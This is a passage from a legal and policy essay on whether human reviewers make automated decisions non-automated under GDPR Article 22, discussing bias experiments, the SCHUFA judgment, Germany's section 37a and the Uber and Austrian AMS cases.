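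The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on both, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. A "generic" AI took account of gender and nationality when predicting who would do well, and a "fair" AI did not.

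The team then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, using the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. The professionals had complete authority, because their choice was final. They saw how the AI had graded each characteristic and knew whether it was generic or fair. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

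| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Lending: points repaid by applicants the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by applicants the AI recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals chose applicants no better than chance, and access to the AI did not improve their results. They followed even its strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, described this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

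The professionals' independence did not protect applicants from discrimination. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and rated both as equally fair. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, introduced a bias against women and worked against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German professionals still chose fewer Italians. The only facts the humans had that the fair AI lacked were the applicants' gender and nationality, so extra information does not always improve a decision.

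The experiment shows that people can have authority, a relevant profession and an explanation on the screen, override often, and still be unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones. It does not show that bankers cannot assess borrowers. Age, income and education are weak predictors of how fast someone adds, and experience in a bank may not help much with a trust game between strangers. The AI's measured lead may also be too large, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and kept no separate set for testing.

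An American experiment found far more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 participants short descriptions of jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and had them choose three of five candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was unqualified for the job and was included to disguise the purpose of the study (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Participants had four minutes for each choice and made 1,526 choices in total.

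Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI with no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Previous experience with hiring or with AI made no difference. Participants who had a low opinion of the AI's recommendations were less affected, but its bias still influenced them. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, so some kinds of preparation may help.

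The choice of candidates helps reconcile the two results. Wilson and colleagues deliberately matched the four serious candidates, so the AI's advice worked as a tie-breaker and following it seemed to have no downside. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in several visible ways, and they had opinions about all of those differences.

The American design also shows a limit on competence that applies to loans. Any of the four candidates deserved an interview, so no single choice was wrong, and the discrimination appears only across many choices. If the lender's software refuses slightly too many people from one neighbourhood, a reviewer who studies one file at a time may find every refusal defensible.

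It is also not obvious who will make a good reviewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people who checked labels suggested by an AI, and found that their attitudes towards AI predicted success better than demographic factors did. A lender advertising for reviewers would find it harder to specify the right degree of scepticism than a qualification. Participants were also less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra effort.

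### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Results like these led Ben Green to reject human oversight as the main protection against bad algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies, including Article 22, which assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argued that the evidence suggests they cannot, because people struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is and their overrides often make decisions worse. He argued that requiring "meaningful" oversight does not solve the problem, because explanations and warnings about automation bias have not reliably improved people's judgment.

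The second part of the argument is that when a government adopts such a policy anyway, a safeguard that doesn't work can legitimise a system that would otherwise be hard to justify. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks each result. The public feels safer than it should, and when something goes wrong, people blame the official instead of the agency or the company that sold the software. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm.

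Green wrote about governments, but the point about legitimacy applies especially to Article 22. If the lender's reviewer passes the test without being able to recognise a wrong refusal, applicants lose the right to contest the decision under Article 22 and get very little in return.

Human oversight fails under some conditions and works under others. Green acknowledges a study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had information from the call as well as the score, as the ICO's argument about outside facts implies they should. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the empirical research uses artificial checking tasks, so it may underestimate how well experienced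 staff perform in their own jobs. Walter (2023) concluded that organisations should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that the overseers prevent harm in that case.

This reply defends human oversight in principle, but a controller could no longer assume that its reviewers are effective and would have to check whether they are. In practice, this requirement is close to the first stage of Green's own proposal.

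Human oversight can also be defended on grounds other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, connects it with accountability and empathy. An applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for a refusal, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But the Working Party's test requires the person to have influence on the result, and someone who signs 200 refusals a day has little opportunity for empathy.

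A CV and a training certificate are weak evidence of a reviewer's competence. Competence is better understood as depending on the person, the particular system and the information on the screen. A loan officer who is competent to review a simple scorecard may not be competent to review a model with 300 variables. Levitina argues that impact assessments should cover the performance of the human reviewers, and the Dutch authority suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result. No binding rule in the GDPR spells out either step.

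The lender could measure competence directly by, for example, giving reviewers 180 refusals it has carefully confirmed as sound, mixed with 20 that contain deliberate mistakes. One reviewer reverses 14 of the faulty refusals and 6 of the sound ones. Another reverses 2 of the faulty ones and 18 of the sound ones. Both have overridden the software 20 times, but the second reversed 10 per cent of each group and so showed no ability to tell them apart.

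Such a trial covers only the kinds of mistake the lender already knows about. It would not reveal a bias against one neighbourhood. To find that, the lender has to look at the outcomes of many cases, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend. It also would not cover loans that the software should have refused, because the lender's reviewer never sees an approval. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), discussing public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers.

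## The SCHUFA ruling and reliance on a score

In the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU held on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies on it heavily. The Court focused on the score, whereas regulators test human involvement by looking at the reviewer. Unlike regulators' guidance, the ruling binds national courts, but it can be read in two ways. On a broad reading, a lender whose staff nearly always follow the software is taking automated decisions, even if the staff have full authority to do otherwise. On a narrow reading, the ruling applies only to scores that one organisation passes to another.

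### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. Its scores predict, for example, how likely someone is to repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates a score by placing the person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the others did. A credit institution refused a loan to a woman known in the judgment as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong.

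SCHUFA told OQ her score (85.96 per cent, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions about contracts. OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

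The Wiesbaden court feared a gap in protection. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask the controller for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, and the bank could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score is already an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

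### How a score became a decision

The Court examined the three conditions of Article 22 in paragraphs 40 to 50 of the judgment. The first is that there must be a decision. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and recital 71 adds that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.

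The second condition is that the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and the Court dealt with it in one paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated in its question. The Court considered how SCHUFA produced the score and did not ask whether anyone at the bank had studied OQ's application.

The phrase "draws strongly" matters only for the third condition, the significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. From this the Court inferred that the score itself affects the person at least significantly. It concluded in paragraph 50 that establishing a score is in itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit.

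Genicot found this order curious, since one would expect the score's influence to help determine whether the score is a decision at all. The order also matters for reviewers, because the Court used the bank's reliance to show how much the score affected OQ, not to show that no human had taken part.

Advocate General Priit Pikamäe's opinion in the case, *Conclusions de l'avocat général* (2023), had paid more attention to the bank. Such opinions do not bind the Court, but they often help to explain the judgment that follows. For Pikamäe, the crucial question was whether the bank had designed its procedure so that the score predetermined the answer. He accepted that a decision could be solely automated even if a person took part, provided that person could not influence the causal link between the score and the outcome. This would generally require the bank's internal rules and practices to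 leave it no discretion in applying the score.

Pikamäe considered this a question of fact for national courts and relied on the Wiesbaden court's account. Human intervention at the bank was still possible in principle. A bank might refuse an applicant with a good score for other reasons, such as a lack of collateral. But it would almost always refuse a consumer with a poor score, even if the investment otherwise looked profitable. Pikamäe concluded that the bank's step was purely formal, and that it would be excessive formalism to treat the bank as the decision-maker just because it formally held the power to decide.

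The Advocate General's proposed answer covered a bank that relies decisively on the score "in accordance with constant practice" (translated from the French). The Court left out those words, so its answer does not expressly require the reliance to be habitual, although the finding about almost all cases describes a habit.

### The argument from circumvention

The Court then checked its conclusion against the purpose of Article 22. It said that the GDPR sets special conditions for automated decisions to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, such as discrimination, and that a broad concept of "decision" makes this protection more effective.

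In paragraph 61, the Court considered the involvement of the applicant, the agency and the bank. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, there would be a risk of circumventing Article 22, because the agency's scoring would escape the article's conditions even though it was automated and largely determined the outcome for the applicant. The Court also accepted the Wiesbaden court's point that the agency would then not have to give an explanation and the bank would generally be unable to give one.

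As a result, a credit agency may not produce such a score unless one of the exceptions applies. SCHUFA could not rely on its clients to provide the human involvement.

### What the Court left open

The Court did not define meaningful human involvement or discuss the Article 29 Working Party's test. It did not examine what any bank employee was allowed to do, or address time per case, staffing or the independence of reviewers. It also gave no threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses 99 per cent of applicants with low scores is presumably covered, but it is much less clear whether a bank that refuses 80 per cent would be.

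The Court of Justice also did not decide whether the bank's refusal was a second automated decision. In paragraph 63 it explained why, "even assuming" that the refusal falls under Article 22, the applicant would still lack information. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The only possible legal basis was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this section was compatible with EU law, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

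### The broad reading

On the broad reading, heavy reliance on a score makes a decision automated even where a reviewer has full authority to depart from it. The argument has three premises:

1. Article 22 applies when an automated output plays a determining role in something that seriously affects a person.
2. An output plays that role if the people who receive it nearly always follow it, whatever power they have to do otherwise. The Court reached its result although a human at the bank could in principle have intervened.
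3. The risk to the person is the same whether the output comes from another company or from the next department.

*Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), a press release issued by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information on the day of the ruling, comes close to this reading. Its heading states that automated decisions "must not play a decisive role", and the commissioner called the judgment ground-breaking for AI-based decisions. According to DataGuidance's summary of the statement, *Hamburg*, an AI system's suggestions may count as decisions if they play a significant role, and whoever takes the final decision needs expertise. The expertise requirement softens the point about suggestions, because expertise would be irrelevant if reliance alone were enough to make a suggestion a decision. The statement is a regulator's opinion and is no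 more binding than other guidance.

The third premise gets some support from an Austrian case about the public employment service, whose advisers worked with a score from the service's own algorithm. The Advocate General's opinion also supports it. Pikamäe noted that Article 22 does not specify whether one body or several must carry out the profiling, scoring and final decision, and did not think outsourcing some of these tasks was essential to the analysis.

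The second premise is weaker. The broad reading comes close to replacing "solely" in Article 22 with "strongly". Pikamäe wrote that the wording of a provision generally sets the limit of its interpretation, so he argued that the automated processing should be the only justification for the bank's treatment of the applicant. A reviewer who studies the file, gives the score great weight and then agrees with it has drawn strongly on the score but has not based the decision solely on it.

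A high rate of agreement may also show only that the score is accurate. If 3 per cent of the refusals proposed by a lender's software are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reverse those and confirm the other 97 per cent. An outsider who saw only the totals might conclude that the software decides. If agreement alone were the test, improving the software would make it harder for the lender to show human involvement, and the lender could pass by having its reviewer overturn some correct refusals.

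Supporters of the broad reading can answer that reliance is different from agreement. People rely on a score if they would have decided differently without it. The Wiesbaden court's finding, as Pikamäe reported it, was partly about reliance in this sense, since a poor score led to refusal even when other facts supported the application. A lender could test for reliance by giving reviewers some files without the score, as the Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests, and comparing the results. If reviewers refuse nearly the same people either way, their high agreement with the score is not a sign of reliance.

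This answer is convincing, but it changes the broad reading. The question becomes whether the reviewer's own judgment makes a difference, which is what the Working Party meant by actual influence on the result. A reviewer who has full authority and uses it independently would then be meaningfully involved, even if they usually agree with the score.

### The narrow reading

The narrow reading limits the ruling to scores that pass between organisations. It leaves the lender with its own software and reviewer where they were before 2023. Its premises come mainly from the text of the judgment:

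1. The Court answered a question about a credit agency that sends a score to a third party, and its formal answer repeats both elements.
2. Its argument about circumvention depends on there being three parties. When one organisation calculates the score and takes the decision, it has the information needed to explain both.
3. The Court used the bank's strong reliance to establish the effect of the score. It found the scoring solely automated because of how SCHUFA produced the score, without considering how much work a human must do to take a decision outside Article 22.

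Genicot similarly described the ruling as covering all situations in which one entity, public or private, produces a score or profile and another uses it. That scope is still broad, since landlords, employers and insurers may all use scores that someone else has calculated, and nothing in the Court's reasoning is specific to loans. Genicot welcomed the result and did not argue that a score used in-house must be treated differently.

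Practising lawyers commenting on the case on Mondaq advised caution about outside scores. They thought that a bank itself makes an automated decision if it decides automatically on the basis of such a score or draws strongly on it. But they also thought that relevant human intervention still takes the decision out of Article 22, even when the score comes from outside.

The main objection to the narrow reading is that it makes a person's rights depend on how companies organise themselves. Suppose a bank buys scores from an agency and refuses almost everyone with a low one. The agency's scoring is an automated decision. If the bank then buys the agency and moves the same model and staff in-house, the ruling no longer applies under the narrow reading, although applicants get the same refusals for the same reasons. Conversely, a bank could bring its scoring under the ruling by moving its scoring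 department into a subsidiary.

Defenders can reply that the bank does not escape Article 22 by moving the model in-house. If its reviewers approve refusals without studying them, the refusals are still solely automated and the applicant gets the safeguards. If the reviewers do study the cases, the applicant loses some rights, but the legislature accepted that when it wrote "solely". This reply works only if regulators and courts examine what the reviewers do. If they accept a job description as enough, a bank that scores applicants itself can avoid the safeguards that the Court applied when a separate company produced the score.

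Genicot raised a further problem that arises on either reading of the ruling. The same score can count as a decision at a bank that treats it as the only criterion but not at one that weighs it against other facts. The agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its clients will use the score. Genicot suggested treating every credit agency score as a decision and pointed to American law, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. A lender that calculates its own scores has less excuse for not knowing how they are used, since it can find out from its staff.

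The narrow reading is the safer account of what the Court decided. The broad reading relies on the Court's reasons, which do rule out the defence that a human later in the process formally has the last word. But they do not show that a reviewer's authority is irrelevant when the reviewer has the time and knowledge to use it. The Court did not have to decide that question in SCHUFA, and a national court that faces it could refer it to the Court.

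### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the explanation

On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled on another credit-scoring case, C-203/22. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good. According to Cuatrecasas' *Transparency in Automated Decisions* (2025), the Court had to clarify what "meaningful information about the logic involved" covers and how the right to that information fits with trade secrets.

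The case therefore concerns what an applicant can learn about an automated decision, which was OQ's original complaint. It does not help choose between the two readings, because the dispute was about the explanation, not a reviewer. But it makes the choice matter more, because a lender that successfully claims human involvement avoids this duty to explain. Mike (2026) argued in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that an explanation is not enough without genuine human oversight. A customer who learns why their score is low still needs someone who can act on a good response.

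### Germany's new scoring law

Germany responded to the ruling by replacing section 31, which the Wiesbaden court had doubted. A 2024 Bundestag bill proposed a new section 37a to reflect the judgment. Parliament passed a revised version on 17 April 2026 as part of a consumer credit law, which was published in the official gazette on 18 May (Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026)). The new rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Omlor's *Problemschwerpunkte des reformierten Verbraucherdarlehensrechts*.

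Section 37a uses the exception in Article 22 for decisions authorised by national law. The text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report on the bill, covers both creating and using a score, which meets one of the Wiesbaden court's objections to section 31. The section applies to scores that predict a person's behaviour for a decision about a contract, and to credit agencies' scores of ability and willingness to pay. The first category can include a lender's own score because it is not limited to agencies.

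In return, the law bars a score from using sensitive data such as health records, or a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts. It also bars scoring minors. On request, whoever creates the score must disclose the data and criteria used, the weight of the most influential ones, what the score means and who received it.

The person can also contest a decision based on the score, state their own view and obtain a decision by a natural person. The section sets no requirements for the authority, training or workload of whoever makes that new decision. The committee explained the provision as carrying over the GDPR's minimum standard, although "decision" sounds stronger than the GDPR's "human intervention" because somebody has to decide the case rather than only look at it.

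The committee report's estimate of what the law will cost business assumes 20,000 challenges a year, each taking 15 minutes at €34 an hour, including gathering data and writing a reply. That comes to €170,000 a year for all the companies affected. The 15 minutes are a budgeting assumption, so a company that spends five minutes on a challenge does not break the law by doing so.

Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, argued in February that an earlier draft failed to create the promised legal certainty and that a complete ban on address and account data would endanger fraud prevention. The ban stayed, but the committee wrote that checks such as automated address matching in online shops fall outside the section. In *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), the credit agency CRIF had called parts of the first draft contrary to EU law. In the Bavarian parliament,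 the Free Voters filed a motion for an early evaluation of the new rule (Bayerischer Landtag, *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*).

Section 37a makes automated scoring lawful on certain conditions, so a German lender has less to lose if a court rejects its argument that a human reviewer was meaningfully involved. The section does not define when a decision is solely automated, so the legislature has left the courts to choose between the two readings.

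### The lender on each reading

The lender in the running example has its own software and a reviewer who signs off 200 proposed refusals a day. If the reviewer reverses two of them, the software's proposal still leads to a refusal in 99 per cent of cases, which is "almost all" by any ordinary standard.

On the broad reading, the lender is taking solely automated decisions despite the one-click override, because the software's output plays the determining role. The lender therefore needs an exception and must provide the accompanying safeguards. On the narrow reading, SCHUFA does not apply, because no score passes between organisations. The applicant can still argue that the reviewer fails the Working Party's test. This argument is strong, because the reviewer has less than two and a half minutes per file and works under a ranking that penalises mistaken overrides. Both readings may well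 therefore lead to the same result.

The narrow and broad readings can lead to different results if the lender improves the reviewers' job. Suppose it drops the ranking, trains its reviewers well and gives each of them 24 files a day, or 20 minutes per file. The reviewers phone applicants when something looks odd, but they still confirm 97 per cent of the refusals because the software is usually right. Under the strictest form of the broad reading, these decisions are still automated, and the lender has spent a lot of money without changing its legal position. Under the narrow reading, the lender has a good case that Article 22 no longer applies. It also has a good case under the version of the broad reading where the test is whether the reviewers' own judgment makes a difference, provided it can show that they would have refused most of the same people without the score.

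If the lender buys its scores from an agency instead, the ruling applies directly on both readings. Where a low score almost always leads to a refusal, the agency makes an automated decision and needs an exception of its own. It cannot avoid this by relying on the lender's reviewer, who has an override button, just as SCHUFA could not rely on its clients. The Court left open whether the lender's refusal is a second automated decision, and the answer would again depend on what the reviewer does with the file.

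## What courts and regulators accept as proof of human involvement

Organisations usually try to prove that a human made a decision by describing their procedures, such as a team that reviews cases, a rule that gives staff the final say, or a training course. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this kind of proof in 2023, ruling that Uber's reviews of drivers accused of fraud were little more than symbolic. In 2025, an Austrian court accepted it and found that job counsellors who used an algorithm made the decisions themselves. Neither ruling depended on how many cases a reviewer handled, how long they spent on each, or whether they risked punishment for disagreeing with the software.

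### Uber's fraud reviews

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the appeal ruling, the drivers lost significant income and had no personal contact with the company. They asked Uber for information about the decisions under Article 15 of the GDPR. The duty to explain a decision's logic applies only if the decision was solely automated, so Uber had a reason to show that people had made these decisions. Uber said that a specialist risk team investigated signs of fraud by hand, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account.

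In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber's decisions were not solely automated. In a parallel case against Ola, a competitor of Uber, the same court found that one decision was fully automated and ordered the company to explain its logic. As far as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) knew, no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding on Uber on 4 April 2023. It rejected the company's "human in the loop" defence and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber had not spoken to the drivers or made clear what qualifications or knowledge its employees had.

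Both courts considered much the same account of Uber's procedure. The District Court found it enough that people took part, whereas the Court of Appeal wanted to know what they contributed. Uber failed to show that the employees were competent and had really examined each driver's case. Their formal authority was hardly the problem, since two employees who could agree to deactivate an account could presumably also decide to leave it active.

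In *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati concludes from the Amsterdam ruling that human intervention cannot be symbolic and must come from someone authorised and competent to change the decision. This is very close to the Article 29 Working Party's test. The ruling therefore gives that test some judicial support, which SCHUFA did not, although it does not bind courts in other countries.

The court held that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the drivers, but it found too little to show that the refusal was wrong in the fourth case. Metikoš (2023) wrote in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on this and two related rulings of the same day, that the court had largely granted the drivers' requests and that the consequences for the right to an explanation were great. In October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply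 in a dispute over two of the drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the drivers' union, ADCU, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

Another Amsterdam judgment is sometimes confused with these. In April 2021 the District Court ordered Uber to reinstate UK drivers because an algorithm had dismissed them (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber did not appear and lost by default, so the judgment shows what happens when a company offers no evidence of human involvement, but it is a poor guide to what evidence would have been enough.

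### Deactivations without a reviewer

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber's risk team did not review everything. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

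CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the result of an investigation of Uber on which the French authority worked with its Dutch counterpart. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Both groups of decisions significantly affected the drivers, who could not earn money on the platform while Uber blocked their accounts. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported that Uber would appeal and that the company denied ever having automated permanent deactivations.

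The authority found that nobody had reviewed these decisions, so the fine, despite its size, reveals little about nominal reviewers. It does show that a company needs evidence of human involvement for each type of decision. If a risk team examines a case only after the software has blocked the driver, its work can count towards a permanent block but not the temporary one.

Uber also faces a collective action over other decisions. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant alleges, but the court has not found, that Uber's system sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention.

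### The Austrian employment service

Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, developed a statistical model called AMAS to help its counsellors judge job seekers' prospects. The AMS planned to make the model compulsory from 1 January 2021. AMAS used ten kinds of data, including age, gender, education, health impairments and care duties, to estimate how likely a person was to be in work for a certain number of days within a given period. It placed each person in a group with high, medium or low chances.

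A person's group affected what help they could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people with medium chances would receive the most intensive support. Those with low chances could still use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training.

The AMS said its counsellors made the final decision. The score was to be a starting point for an interview, in which the counsellor could learn about matters AMAS left out, such as motivation, debts, addiction and housing. If the job seeker disagreed with the counsellor's assessment, the counsellor had to record the disagreement.

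In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by the start of 2021. The authority conceded that internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, but objected that they were not binding on the AMS, so nobody could review whether it complied. It also argued that counsellors might routinely adopt the score because consultations had become shorter.

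The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It relied on the guidelines, further instructions to staff, and training meant to stop counsellors from accepting the score without question. The court did not assess the argument about shorter consultations. In its view, the case concerned only whether the processing was lawful, and whether the AMS made sure its staff followed the rules was a separate question.

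This separation makes human involvement very easy to prove. An organisation could win by writing a good manual, even if its staff had no time to follow it. The objection is weaker against a system that is not yet in full use, because a court can't examine routine decisions that nobody has taken. But the court could still ask how long the interviews would last and what the counsellors would have to do in them.

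The authority appealed, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA ruling before deciding. Two weeks after that ruling, it set the lower court's judgment aside in Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The court reasoned that AMAS could be an automated decision even though counsellors had the final say, because the bank in SCHUFA had it too. A possibly "purely formal" separation between the score and the decision made no difference (translated from the German).

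According to the court, the training and instructions might justify the assumption that counsellors did not classify people exclusively on the basis of AMAS, but they did not rule out that AMAS was decisive for the classification. The lower court had treated these two questions as one. Since the AMS both calculated and used the score, the court was applying SCHUFA within a single organisation, in line with the broad reading of that ruling.

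The Supreme Administrative Court could not decide whether AMAS broke the law, because the lower court had made no detailed findings about how counsellors were to use the score, which other factors they would consider and how much these would count. It sent the case back and required an oral hearing.

### What persuaded the Austrian court in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. By PPC Land's account, it accepted much more than a rule about the final say:

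- Counsellors always interviewed job seekers before assessing their chances.
- They had the power, and even the duty, to depart from AMAS when their own assessment differed.
- AMAS could not overwrite a counsellor's correction.
- Counsellors could read a detailed explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check a doubtful one.
- Employment offices tracked the changes counsellors made, so that they could step in if someone routinely accepted the score.
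- Each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

The evidence still included counsellors' training, which now covered the facts the model missed. For example, AMAS sorted education into only three levels, so counsellors had to consider a person's actual qualifications. The court concluded that counsellors' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court replied that it saw no indications that the counsellors would treat AMAS as decisive despite clear instructions and controls. This is a weak answer to the experts, because automation bias can affect even counsellors who follow their instructions. A counsellor swayed by a score may sincerely believe that the assessment is their own.

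Tracking changes is better evidence, because it could have shown whether the instructions worked. Few corrections might mean that AMAS was accurate, but an office could at least investigate a counsellor who never made any. However, the court was mostly judging a plan, because the AMS had run a pilot from the end of 2018 but compulsory use never began. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that in autumn 2020 the ban had forced the AMS to delete everything connected with AMAS.

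Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said the service would not revive the project, in which it had invested about €2.5 million. So there will be no record of whether busy counsellors would have used their power to correct the scores. The court did not permit an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

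The Austrian counsellors met the person before deciding, whereas Uber's employees did not speak to the drivers. An interview gives the reviewer facts the software lacks and leaves evidence that a court can check. These two cases do not establish that contact is legally required, and a reviewer could probably assess some simple decisions properly from the file alone.

### Organisations that did not know

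Some organisations cannot say whether a human was involved. The Dutch tax administration uses automated tools to flag people and small businesses as risks. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked for information about these tools, and the tax administration replied in April. The authority then wrote to the responsible state secretary on 8 August (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

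The administration was using more than 100 such tools. For over half of them, it had based the selection criteria on general experience or had not documented its reasons for the criteria. Human intervention did not always take place, and in some cases the administration did not know whether it had. The authority urgently requested a plan by 1 December 2025 for checking the tools against Article 22 and other requirements.

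The authority acknowledged that an automated selection does not always need a reviewer, because Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects. For instance, if selection only leads an inspector to open a file, the inspector may provide the human involvement before anything happens to the taxpayer. But the authority wanted the administration to ensure that significant consequences followed only after meaningful human involvement, and that selection did not automatically cause other serious effects.

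The tax administration told the authority that it preferred to speak of a "meaningful human contribution" to a decision (translated from the Dutch), to distinguish this from the review people can demand afterwards. It therefore understood the difference between involvement and intervention, but could not show that the involvement took place.

The Ministerie van Financiën's internal note *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) reported the authority's conclusion that the available information was not enough to establish whether the tax administration complied with Article 22. According to the note, either meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did. The note also said that the administration would draw up the plan. The authority's letter was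 a request within a five-year supervision programme, not a fine or a finding that any particular decision was unlawful.

In March 2026, the ICO reported on UK employers who probably did not realise they were making solely automated hiring decisions. Its research covered more than 30 employers but did not rule on individual rejections.

An employer could easily make this mistake in good faith. If 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads only the 30 applications that the software ranks highest, the software alone has rejected 470 applicants. The employer may still believe that people make all its hiring decisions, because the recruiter chooses whom to interview and a manager chooses whom to hire. The recruiter's notes on the 30 applications are good evidence of human involvement in those cases, but they are no evidence of it in the other 470.

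### Who has to prove what

The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles, including lawfulness. This accountability duty is binding law, and the Court of Justice repeated it in SCHUFA. It supports the Dutch authority's demand that the tax administration document its human involvement, but it does not determine who loses a court case if the judge cannot tell whether a reviewer really took part.

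In Dutch civil cases, a party must normally prove the facts it relies on, so a driver who claims that software made the decision would have to prove it. But the Court of Appeal held Uber's silence about its employees' qualifications against the company. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a blog at Leiden University, raise the question of whether one of the related rulings of 4 April 2023 partly reversed the burden of proof.

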